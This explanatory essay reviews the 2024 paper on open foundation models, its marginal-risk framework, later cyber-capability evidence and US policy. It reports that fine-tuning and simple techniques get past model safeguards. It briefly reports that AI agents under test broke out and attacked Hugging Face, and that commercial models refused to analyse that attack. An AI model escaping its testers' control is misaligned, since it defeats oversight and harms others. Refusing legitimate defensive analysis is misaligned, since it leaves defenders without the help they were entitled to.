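# "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024), co-authored by Peter Henderson

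## What is the paper, and what does it say open models are good for?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, is a position paper about AI models that anyone can download. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The authors argue that open models have benefits, most of which depend on certain conditions. They also argue that for most kinds of misuse, nobody had yet shown how much open models add to the risk that closed models and search engines already pose. They draw on existing research rather than new experiments.

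Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led the paper, which appeared on 27 February 2024. Stanford CRFM's project page of the same title (2024) lists 25 authors from 16 organisations. Most are academics or work at non-profits, but some work at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release open models. A note on the paper states that the authors' views are not necessarily those of their employers. The paper was later selected for an oral presentation at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and appears in the proceedings as *Position: On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

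### Weights, and the quarrel over releasing them

Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it outputs, are widely available, and closed otherwise. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Meta's Llama 2 is open, while OpenAI's GPT-4 is closed because users can reach it only through the company's own service.

The paper deliberately sets a low bar for calling a model open. A developer can keep the training data and code secret, set an age limit and forbid certain uses in the licence, and the model still counts. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI also requires detailed information about the training data, as Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their split between open and closed models is "reductive, but useful". They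 keep it because releasing weights is irreversible, whereas the developer of a closed model can, at least in theory, cut off someone who abuses it.

By 2024 the dispute over open models was five years old. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models, but held back the larger ones because it feared they would be used to mass-produce disinformation. It released them in stages until November and found no evidence of misuse during that time. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with built-in filters against pornography. Users with the weights got round the filters, and sexual images of real people who had not consented soon spread across the internet. In March 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. The weights leaked almost at once, and two US senators, Josh Hawley and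 Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with their concerns.

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to report on open models. The paper grew out of a workshop held a month earlier, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the paper (2024). In December 2023, nine of the paper's future co-authors and one other person published a policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023).

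The brief is more openly advocacy than the paper. It argues that policy should support open models, and warns that licensing schemes, or liability for what others do with a model, would fall hardest on open developers. It calls the evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline, "quite limited". It concedes that open models' role in producing non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material is better documented, but argues that licensing the most expensive models would miss those harms because the image generators behind them cost far less to train. The paper keeps most of this position, qualifies the benefits more, and adds a six-step framework for assessing misuse risk.

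### Henderson's part

Peter Henderson is listed thirteenth among the paper's 25 authors. He is an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton and works on AI and law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Peter Henderson*. The paper credits no passage to him individually, so it is evidence that he put his name to the whole paper, but of little else. He was not an author of the December brief.

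Henderson's own research bears on one of the paper's premises. In 2023 he, Xiangyu Qi and others found that fine-tuning, or further training that changes how an existing model behaves, can weaken the safeguards of both open and closed models. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei, Henderson and colleagues cautioned against relying on safeguards that supposedly survive such changes, because tests can easily make them look more durable than they are.

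Henderson drew a policy lesson from the 2023 work in his own article for Stanford HAI, *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023). He suggested that policymakers stop treating open versus closed as a binary, since a closed model that customers can fine-tune has risks closer to those of an open one. This is in slight tension with the paper he co-authored three months later, which divides models into open and closed, although Kapoor and colleagues cite the research and accept his point about closed models.

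Progress since then has been uneven. Researchers at Oxford, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered potentially harmful knowledge out of the training data, and Christ Church, Oxford reports that the resulting models resist later malicious changes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including Henderson and Bommasani, found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that most technical reports on frontier open models include no tests of tampering. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still lists some of the newer approaches as promising but not yet demonstrated at frontier scale.

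### Five properties that cut both ways

Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the harms of open models to the same five properties. The paper provides most of the entries for a table of each property's benefits and harms, though it doesn't include such a table.

Open models most obviously broaden access. Restrictions on who may use a model are hard to enforce, as the LLaMA leak showed, so widely released weights are in effect available to the public. Students, small firms and fraudsters can all get models they could not have trained themselves, but they still need skill and hardware to use them. These requirements remain a strong filter. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that only a small part of the market for AI services can turn published weights into a working service.

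People who have a model's weights can also customise it far more freely than closed developers allow. They can fine-tune it, prune it, or compress it to run on a cheaper machine. Developers have done this to improve performance in Thai and to build medical models. Others have done it to generate sexual images of particular people or to remove a model's safeguards through further training.

A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own hardware without sending patient records or client accounts to the developer. But local use also prevents the developer from seeing what people do with the model or stepping in when someone uses it for a scam. However, many people run open models through hosting companies, which know which models their customers use, and developers could arrange some monitoring with them.

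Finally, nobody can withdraw an open release. A developer can ask a download site to remove the files, but users keep their existing copies and can share them. This is probably the worst of the five properties if a model turns out to be dangerous. It also helps scientists, because the model used in a published experiment remains available, whereas closed developers regularly retire their models.

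### Five benefits and their limits

The first benefit Kapoor and colleagues list is that open models spread the power to decide what model behaviour is acceptable. The developer of a closed model decides this alone, and Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the position of social media platforms. Developers who build on an open model can decide differently. This is the only benefit for which they give no limit, and it could use one, because releasing the weights lets users override a developer's refusal to help with a crime as well as its prudish restrictions.

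They are more guarded about innovation. Firms can adapt an open model to their own confidential data without handing that data over. But open developers generally do not see the feedback and usage logs that help closed developers improve their products, and a model that everyone has customised differently offers weaker economies of scale. Developers do customise open models. Longpre and colleagues found that groups that compress, convert and repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in their data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

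"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" argues that open models help science by allowing research that is impossible through a developer's interface. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings, or to run it without safety filters, for instance to simulate how real people, including abusive ones, behave online. But the weights are not enough to tell whether a model has amplified the biases in its training data, or whether it scored well on a test because it had already seen the questions. That requires access to the training data. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) have since strengthened the case for weights in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, arguing that in many experiments valid conclusions depend on information that only open models currently provide.

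Scientists use open models heavily. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, found that 78% of the foundation models adopted in research since 2019 were open, and that scientists customised open models in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed models. However, much of this use is image analysis with small, old models, and use of closed models was growing much faster.

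Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, provides newer evidence on language models. Dunivin searched 21 million articles and looked at papers that relied on a single family of language models, where the choice best indicates preference. The share of these papers using open families reached 44% in the first half of 2026. Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, made up about 60% of that open use, and researchers at Chinese institutions had more than twice the odds of choosing an open model. Dunivin therefore warns against interpreting the rise as a turn to open science. Cost, performance and geography may explain much of it.

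*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cautions that releasing a model's weights makes outside scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee any disclosure about data, labour or effects on society. Of the paper's caveats, this one has held up best. The paper cites the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by an overlapping team, in which major open developers tended to disclose more than closed ones. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) still found open developers ahead on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models matter far more, averaged 30, below the mean of about 41 for all companies. Longpre and colleagues found that downloads have also shifted towards less transparent models. Those with available training data fell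 from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

The last benefit has two parts, one of which is reducing monoculture, the danger that many products rely on the same model and fail together. The paper compares this to Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that exposed huge numbers of computers at once because so many used Intel or ARM designs. It says customised models may behave more diversely, which would reduce the harm from a shared failure. The "may" is important because a hundred variants of one base model could well share its flaws.

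The other idea is market concentration. They put the cost of training the Llama 2 series at about $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of GPU time at the February 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour. Anyone who builds on Llama 2 avoids that cost. The sum covers only computing time, and is small compared with the $170 million that Taboga quotes as an estimate for the compute behind Llama 3.1-405B, a later Meta model. Free weights now save newcomers much more than they did, and leave them more dependent on the few companies that can still pay for training.

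Download figures are mixed on whether concentration has fallen. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI once accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face, but only a marginal share by 2025. Concentration then began to rise again as DeepSeek and Qwen pulled ahead. According to Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. Kapoor and colleagues never expected open models to reduce concentration further up the supply chain, in chips and computing, and there is little sign that they have. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, according to Taboga.

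### What economists have measured since

Kapoor and colleagues called the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented" and urged competition regulators to measure it. They also cautioned that openness may do little for choice or cost if people pick models mainly for quality. Researchers have since published figures on cost and market share. Innovation is harder to measure, and the figures on traffic and prices barely capture it.

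The best-known estimate comes from a study by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, which Eastwood describes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* From May to September 2025, they tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between many models. Open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance and cost 87% less to run, but accounted for only about 20% of use. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers would cut their bills by more than 70% if they switched to a better and cheaper open model wherever one existed, which would save about $25 billion a year across the whole market.

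This figure is a rough estimate of a forgone benefit. It leaves out the cost of switching and extrapolates from a site that handles about 1% of world spending on running models.

Customers have since shifted toward open models, at least on OpenRouter. Taboga finds that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, with nearly all of the drop in the last six months. Traffic to those closed models still grew almost fortyfold, but the market as a whole grew faster. Taboga's explanation is that customers buy a service, which includes servers, tools and a company to hold liable as well as the model's weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it couldn't serve all the demand. The savings are still large enough for some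 customers to switch. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

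## How does the paper measure the added risk, and what did it find?

People can use open models to write scam emails, look for flaws in software and make fake sexual images, but they were doing all of this before open models existed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore focus on marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add beyond a baseline such as web search or closed models. A low marginal risk doesn't mean that people are safe, because the existing danger may already be severe.

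The term caused confusion as soon as the authors announced the paper on their blog. One reader thought they meant the risk was low, and suggested they ask the company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief. An author replied that they were comparing open models with the alternatives, and weren't claiming that the risk was small.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapt threat modelling, a computer security practice in which analysts work out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what defences already exist. Their version has six steps, which an analyst repeats for each misuse vector, or specific way of deliberately causing harm.

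The analyst first identifies the threat by naming the misuse vector, describing how someone would carry it out, and stating who that person is and what resources they have, since a lone hacker works differently from a state intelligence service. "Cyberattacks" is too broad a category because writing malware and finding flaws in software need separate analyses, though researchers often group them together.

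The analyst then sets out how much of this harm happens without open models (the existing risk) and what defences, including laws, already exist against it. For example, spear-phishing, in which scammers send emails tailored to a particular victim, was common before open models, and email providers and operating systems already try to catch it.

The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add. A language model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus only duplicates an existing risk, and a phishing email that existing filters would catch adds little risk, whether a person or a model wrote it. But open models can also make new harms possible, such as sexual images of a particular person, or overwhelm a defence that used to work. The analyst can repeat the comparison with other baselines, including hypothetical ones. If the alternative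 is to offer the model only through the developer's own service, the analyst has to examine how well that service's safeguards work, not assume that they do. The paper's evidence that such safeguards can fail includes Henderson's research on fine-tuning.

Defences also change, so the fifth step is to estimate how easily people could strengthen them against the new risk, perhaps with help from open models. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainty and assumptions behind the result, such as how fast models will improve, what they will cost to run, or how quickly criminals will adapt. The paper's own verdict on cybersecurity depends heavily on such assumptions.

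### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues found seven misuse vectors in the literature on open models and chose one study of each. The studies cover spear-phishing (Hazell, 2023), cybersecurity (Seger and colleagues, 2023), disinformation (Musser, 2023), biosecurity (Gopal and colleagues, 2023), voice-cloning scams (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII (Lakatos, 2023), and child sexual abuse material, or CSAM (Thiel and colleagues, 2023). The table gives Kapoor and colleagues' judgement of whether each study addressed each step.

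| Misuse vector | Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | Hazell | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cybersecurity | Seger and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disinformation | Musser | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biosecurity | Gopal and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
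| Voice-cloning scams | Ovadya and Whittlestone | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| NCII | Lakatos | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| CSAM | Thiel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the studies clearly identified a threat but gave much less evidence that open models made it worse. Musser, for example, found that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But propagandists also have to run fake accounts and evade moderators, and Kapoor and colleagues think this probably costs more than the writing. Lakatos linked the growth of services for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) to open models, but didn't compare open models with closed ones or Photoshop.

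Only the CSAM study covered every step. As a baseline, Thiel and colleagues reported that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums they studied. They described the laws and databases of known images that already helped contain the problem. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, and explained that users had disabled its watermarks and that investigators would have to pick out real victims from a growing number of generated images. They also discussed several possible new defences and the shortcomings of each.

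The biosecurity study did worst. Gopal and colleagues at MIT looked at what someone without training could learn from an open model about obtaining pandemic pathogens, and concluded that preventing the spread of model weights appeared necessary. But they didn't check how much of this information was already on the internet, or discuss controls on buying raw materials or DNA synthesisers, which might stop someone who had the information. RAND and OpenAI soon compared people who used a language model with people who had only the internet. Neither found that the models of the time made people significantly better at finding the information.

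Kapoor and colleagues stress that a study can be incomplete without being flawed, but an incomplete study doesn't show, on its own, that open models increase the risk. They are more critical in their blog post, where they call the MIT study "a cautionary tale".

The paper's own review is also weak, because it scores only one study for each misuse vector. That isn't a systematic review, and it doesn't show what the rest of the literature had found. Biosecurity is the clearest example, because the paper cites the RAND and OpenAI studies in a footnote but scores only the study by Gopal and colleagues. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019, before most of the models in dispute existed. The paper may well have been right that research in early 2024 was insufficient for most misuse vectors, but seven hand-picked studies are weak evidence for that claim.

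A reader of the blog raised a good objection to the spear-phishing score. Hazell had shown that language models can help scale up these attacks, so the reader asked how the table could show no evidence of marginal risk. An author answered that Hazell had shown only that models can write the emails, not that the emails get past existing defences or that open models are more dangerous here than closed ones. Another author added that even a closed model can't be made to refuse, because nothing in the text reveals the scam. The harm is in the link or attachment, which the model is never given.

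The reader replied that a company running a closed service can see its users' accounts and all their requests, so it is much more likely to spot a phishing campaign. This is a fair point, and the paper lists weaker monitoring as a property of open models. The paper is right about what Hazell's study proved, but that doesn't mean open and closed models are equally risky for phishing.

### Two worked examples

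Kapoor and colleagues then apply the framework themselves, first to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software. The possible attackers range from lone hackers to states. The existing risk was high because one exploitable flaw can be enough for an attacker, so defenders have to worry about all of them. Attackers had also long had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders could run the same tools on their own code first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.

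The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether they ran on open models. Closed models didn't offer clear protection either, because a criminal's request to find a flaw looks much like one from a programmer who wants to fix it. In a small demonstration, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both found the flaw in the same piece of code. New defences looked promising, as Google was already using language models to improve its fuzzing and to explain suspicious files. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low.

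This verdict relied on some large assumptions. One was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, including those built on open models, and would invest in using them. Another was that more capable models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The second example is digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which individuals and online groups make of public figures and people they know. Again the harm was not new, since people had used Photoshop for it for years and a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler AI techniques. Existing defences were weak because the software was widely available and ran on ordinary computers, though platforms could remove images and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinated takedowns across platforms.

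Here open models had clearly made the problem worse. People had used them to make vast numbers of these images over the previous two years, with documented victims. Once someone had fine-tuned a model to depict a particular person, others could use it without the skill that Photoshop requires. Developers of closed models could enforce safeguards against such images, but users could easily bypass the safeguards on open models.

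New defences also looked difficult to put in place. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more feasible to crack down on models built specifically for non-consensual intimate imagery and on the distribution of the images. But they doubted that new laws would work well against anonymous or encrypted channels, and assumed that people would keep misusing models already released, even if future ones had robust safeguards. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

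Both kinds of misuse existed before open models, so the different verdicts have other causes. There was ample evidence of harm from altered images, but the authors knew of none from automated vulnerability detection. A tool that finds software flaws also helps the people who fix them, while an image generator does little for the person depicted. The verdict on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) was based mainly on harm that had already happened, whereas the cybersecurity verdict depended on defenders keeping their advantage as models improved.

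### The cyber verdict in 2026

Kapoor and colleagues warned in their blog post that minimal marginal risk in 2024 didn't rule out risk later. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applied the idea of marginal risk to AI in cybersecurity more broadly, and suggested that AI might be more useful to attackers than people had expected.

*SoK*, a review of the evidence by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), reports that by October 2026 open models could find real vulnerabilities and confirm them without human help, and were right about as often as an expert. In one test on real-world software, 94.5% of the flaws reported with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, were genuine.

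Closed models' lead has also shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that in July 2026 the leading open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On tasks that both could solve reliably, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the comparable closed model cost $12.50. However, the simulated networks in these tests had no active defenders.

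The gap soon looked even narrower. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On one test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners four months earlier.

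That comparison comes from Anthropic, which also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this result. But if the result is even roughly right, it weakens the 2024 paper's argument that closed models offered no clear protection.

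The assumption that defenders would have better access has held for some defenders. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the large American firms that received early access to Mythos Preview. These firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, though the study can't show whether customers installed the fixes.

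This advantage came from a closed model that most defenders, including independent researchers, couldn't use, so it isn't quite what Kapoor and colleagues had in mind. Such a head start now lasts months. Open models can matter more to defenders without that access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked Hugging Face. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites Hugging Face's account that commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so the company ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

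It is harder to tell whether the balance between attack and defence has changed. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few records list the tool used to find the flaw, so AI's share of the increase is unknown. The usual time from disclosure to a known attack hasn't shortened noticeably, and neither has the time vendors take to issue a fix. Defenders may be keeping up, or attackers may not yet be using these models on a large scale.

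Defenders need people to repair software as well as tools that find its flaws, and there are signs of strain. When AI-assisted programs sent large batches of reports to outside maintainers, only 5% to 25% of the reports had led to fixes, although bulk reporting had a poor record before language models too.

The 2024 paper's conclusion therefore no longer accurately describes what open models can do for an attacker. It is still unknown whether open models have caused more successful attacks than closed models alone would have. Casper, Bommasani, Henderson and others also write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

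### Limits and recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether a developer should release a model. It estimates the added risk but can't weigh it against the benefits or count what society loses if the model stays closed. It also covers only known kinds of risk, which is a serious gap because nobody can undo a release. They separately leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over, which they call speculative.

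The last limit they admit is that using the framework to identify a useful defence doesn't ensure that anyone will adopt it. To reduce NCII, for example, the developers of open image models would have to coordinate with social media platforms and with sites such as Civitai, where people share customised models.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" asks developers of open models to state which safety measures they have taken and which they expect others to take. It asks companies that build on a model to check this before adopting it, so that neither side assumes the other has done the work. Researchers should describe the existing situation, use realistic threats, and look at every stage of a misuse, including those that involve no AI. The paper also asks competition regulators to measure the economic benefits of open models.

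The advice to policymakers is the most contentious. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund research on the risks that is independent of AI developers. If it shows a significant marginal risk, governments should consider further measures, which might include better protection for the systems that attackers target. Until then, governments should impose heavy compliance burdens on open developers only with sufficient justification, which in practice puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They repeat the December brief's warning about liability, and are also wary of requiring developers to ensure that a model's output is watermarked, because an open developer has little control over what others do with the model.

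## How did the US government's inquiry use the paper?

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and then send him a report with recommendations. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were models that help novices make biological weapons, that automate cyberattacks, or that evade human control.

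NTIA, an agency within the Commerce Department, ran the inquiry. It asked for comments in February 2024, the month Kapoor and colleagues released their paper, and received 332. It also held two public events before publishing its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024.

### The comment Henderson signed

On 27 March 2024, Henderson, Kapoor, Bommasani and 18 others sent NTIA a six-page comment, available from Stanford HAI (2024). They all signed in a personal capacity. No passage in the comment or the paper is credited to Henderson alone, but by signing the comment he endorsed some specific requests.

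The signatories mainly asked NTIA to put marginal risk at the centre of its report. They wanted it to direct government agencies to assess marginal risk, fund research on it and consider it when buying AI systems. They also asked for more funding for research on the risks of both open and closed models, and suggested that policymakers consider requiring developers to disclose more to the government and the public.

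They told NTIA that it had too little evidence to make a decisive recommendation about the risks. For misuse other than CSAM and NCII, they thought concern was warranted but that substantive requirements for developers should wait for substantial evidence. Even for CSAM and NCII, they thought it might be best to intervene downstream of the weights, for example by tracing how people use the models. They also repeated the December brief's warning about liability.

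The signatories were blunter than the paper, telling NTIA that only the CSAM study had given persuasive evidence of marginal risk and that some other risks had received "disproportionate policy attention".

### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA adopted marginal risk as its basic approach. Its definition, in the report's *Background* chapter, covers the additional risks and benefits that widely available weights bring compared with closed foundation models or other technologies. Kapoor and colleagues had applied the idea only to the risk of deliberate misuse, so NTIA's version is broader.

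It is also stricter, because a risk or benefit counts only if it meets three conditions. It must differ in size between open and closed dual-use models. It must be greater for dual-use models than for smaller AI models and for technologies such as search engines. It must also come from future models and go beyond what existing open models already allow.

The first two conditions resemble the paper's comparison with closed models and existing technology. The third isn't part of the paper's definition, although Kapoor and colleagues allow an analyst to choose other baselines. NTIA added it because nobody can undo a release, so a restriction would work best on models that aren't out yet. NTIA considered this condition most relevant to policies that would restrict weights.

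The drawback is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. If developers release ten models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, each may add little marginal risk while the total risk grows a great deal. NTIA warned that its approach doesn't make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist. But it didn't explain how an official should apply that warning to a model only slightly worse than those already available.

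### How much influence did the paper have?

NTIA wrote that commenters generally agreed with a marginal risk approach. It supported this in footnote 30 with quotations credited to 17 commenters, and also cited the paper. The footnote is good evidence that the idea had caught on by mid-2024, though weaker evidence than it first appears.

NTIA appears to have treated the comment Henderson signed as two separate comments. It credits the footnote's first quotation to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, but the quoted text is the second paragraph of the comment Henderson signed. It then quotes the same comment under Bommasani's name.

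The AI Policy and Governance Working Group had sent its own comment on the same day, *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024), which Bommasani signed but Henderson didn't. The group used the paper's definition of marginal risk but was more cautious about policy. It opposed wholesale restrictions but called for "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests matched to the risk of a release. It also wanted developers to disclose more, and proposed trials in which they would release a model in stages or give outsiders controlled access to parts of it.

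Many of the others in the footnote were connected to the paper or had a stake in the outcome. Meta, GitHub, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, all had ties to its authors. Businesses such as Databricks had commercial reasons to oppose restrictions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's citation of Kapoor and colleagues is more telling because it came in a comment about biological risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries about AI causing human extinction, also sent NTIA a comment but isn't in the footnote.

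Other parts of the report provide better evidence of the paper's influence. In its *Societal Risks and Well-Being* chapter, NTIA defined marginal risk by quoting the paper directly. It also cited the paper's explanation of why open models make non-consensual intimate imagery worse, and its argument that more disinformation may not matter much.

But NTIA didn't follow the paper on phishing. It thought phishing and similar tricks might be where open models gave cyber attackers the most extra help in the near term, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had found no evidence of marginal risk in the phishing study they reviewed. NTIA took a definition and some of its arguments from the paper, but nothing in its report shows that it would have reached a different conclusion without them, especially as so many commenters opposed restrictions for their own reasons.

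### The problem of small image models

NTIA agreed with Kapoor and colleagues, for much the same reasons, that open models had worsened the problem of sexual abuse imagery, and it concluded that they increased the marginal risk of both NCII and CSAM. It found that most of this material came from open models and that the volume could overwhelm both platforms and the police. It acknowledged that closed models weren't safe either, since someone had used one to make the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

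This finding is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside its scope, and no open image generator exceeded that size at the time. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had used to make CSAM, has 860 million parameters. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from these smaller models. But under its second condition, smaller models are part of the baseline, so harm they already cause shouldn't count as marginal risk from larger ones.

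NTIA was right to consider the harm for which it had the best evidence. The executive order was wrong to use model size as a rough guide to danger. The December 2023 brief had made much the same point about licensing based on cost. NTIA noted that size is a poor guide to what a model can do and recommended that the government develop better measures.

### No restrictions, but be ready

In a fact sheet issued with the report, NTIA (2024) said the government should watch for risks but not restrict the weights of currently available systems. Its full conclusion, in the *Recommendations* chapter, was more even-handed. There, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to conclude that they would never be justified. It added that a ban would make it harder to gather the missing evidence.

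NTIA wanted the government to prepare for a different answer by collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. Officials would keep a list of possible harms, including unlikely ones. For each harm, they would choose early warning signs, set a threshold for each sign and plan possible responses. If a sign crossed its threshold, the government would consider stepping in. It might restrict the release of weights or require a licence, but it might instead control physical materials, improve email filters or help victims. These thresholds could also limit the problem of the rising baseline, as long as officials didn't move them after every release.

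NTIA conceded that research on existing models can't measure in advance how much risk a future release will add, so evidence that would justify restricting weights might arrive only after developers had released the dangerous models, which is too late for open weights. Requiring proof of marginal risk before acting therefore favours release, even if nobody intends it to.

NTIA recommended studying closed models because open ones tend to catch up with them. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, officials have time to decide what to do before an open model matches it. NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway" and urged the government to measure it. It also recommended auditing the leading closed models, with compulsory audits where appropriate.

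The plan is sensible, but it depends on the government testing models and acting quickly, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The time to act is also short, only a few months for cyber skills in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

NTIA also wrote the report when American open models were ahead of most closed models from other countries. One of its worries was that China would use American weights to advance its own AI. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models were Chinese by September 2026. An American restriction on releases would have little effect on those models. NTIA had recognised that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement with other countries.

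### Federal policy since 2025

The plan soon lost its legal backing. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NTIA's recommendations had never been binding, but they relied partly on the order, including a provision under which the government collected safety test results from certain developers.

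The two administrations differed less on whether to restrict open weights. Under Biden, the Commerce Department wrote an export rule for model weights that exempted published ones, because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as *The open weight paradox* quotes it. The Trump administration later dropped the whole rule. It has also seen advanced open models as having geostrategic value, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

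In June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that brought back testing in a narrower form. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that its section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

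The White House showed companies the details of its framework on 4 August but didn't publish them. Unnamed sources in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, said the framework covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though open American models might be added if they made a breakthrough. In October the framework was still secret, and it remained unclear which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

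Testing closed models first is close to what NTIA had in mind, since the abilities of closed models preview what open models will do. But the new tests focus on cyber abilities, whereas NTIA wanted the government to track a wide range of harms and publish test results where possible. By leaving out open models, the government also misses the stage when it could still influence their release. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer could not suspend access to a model whose weights were already public.

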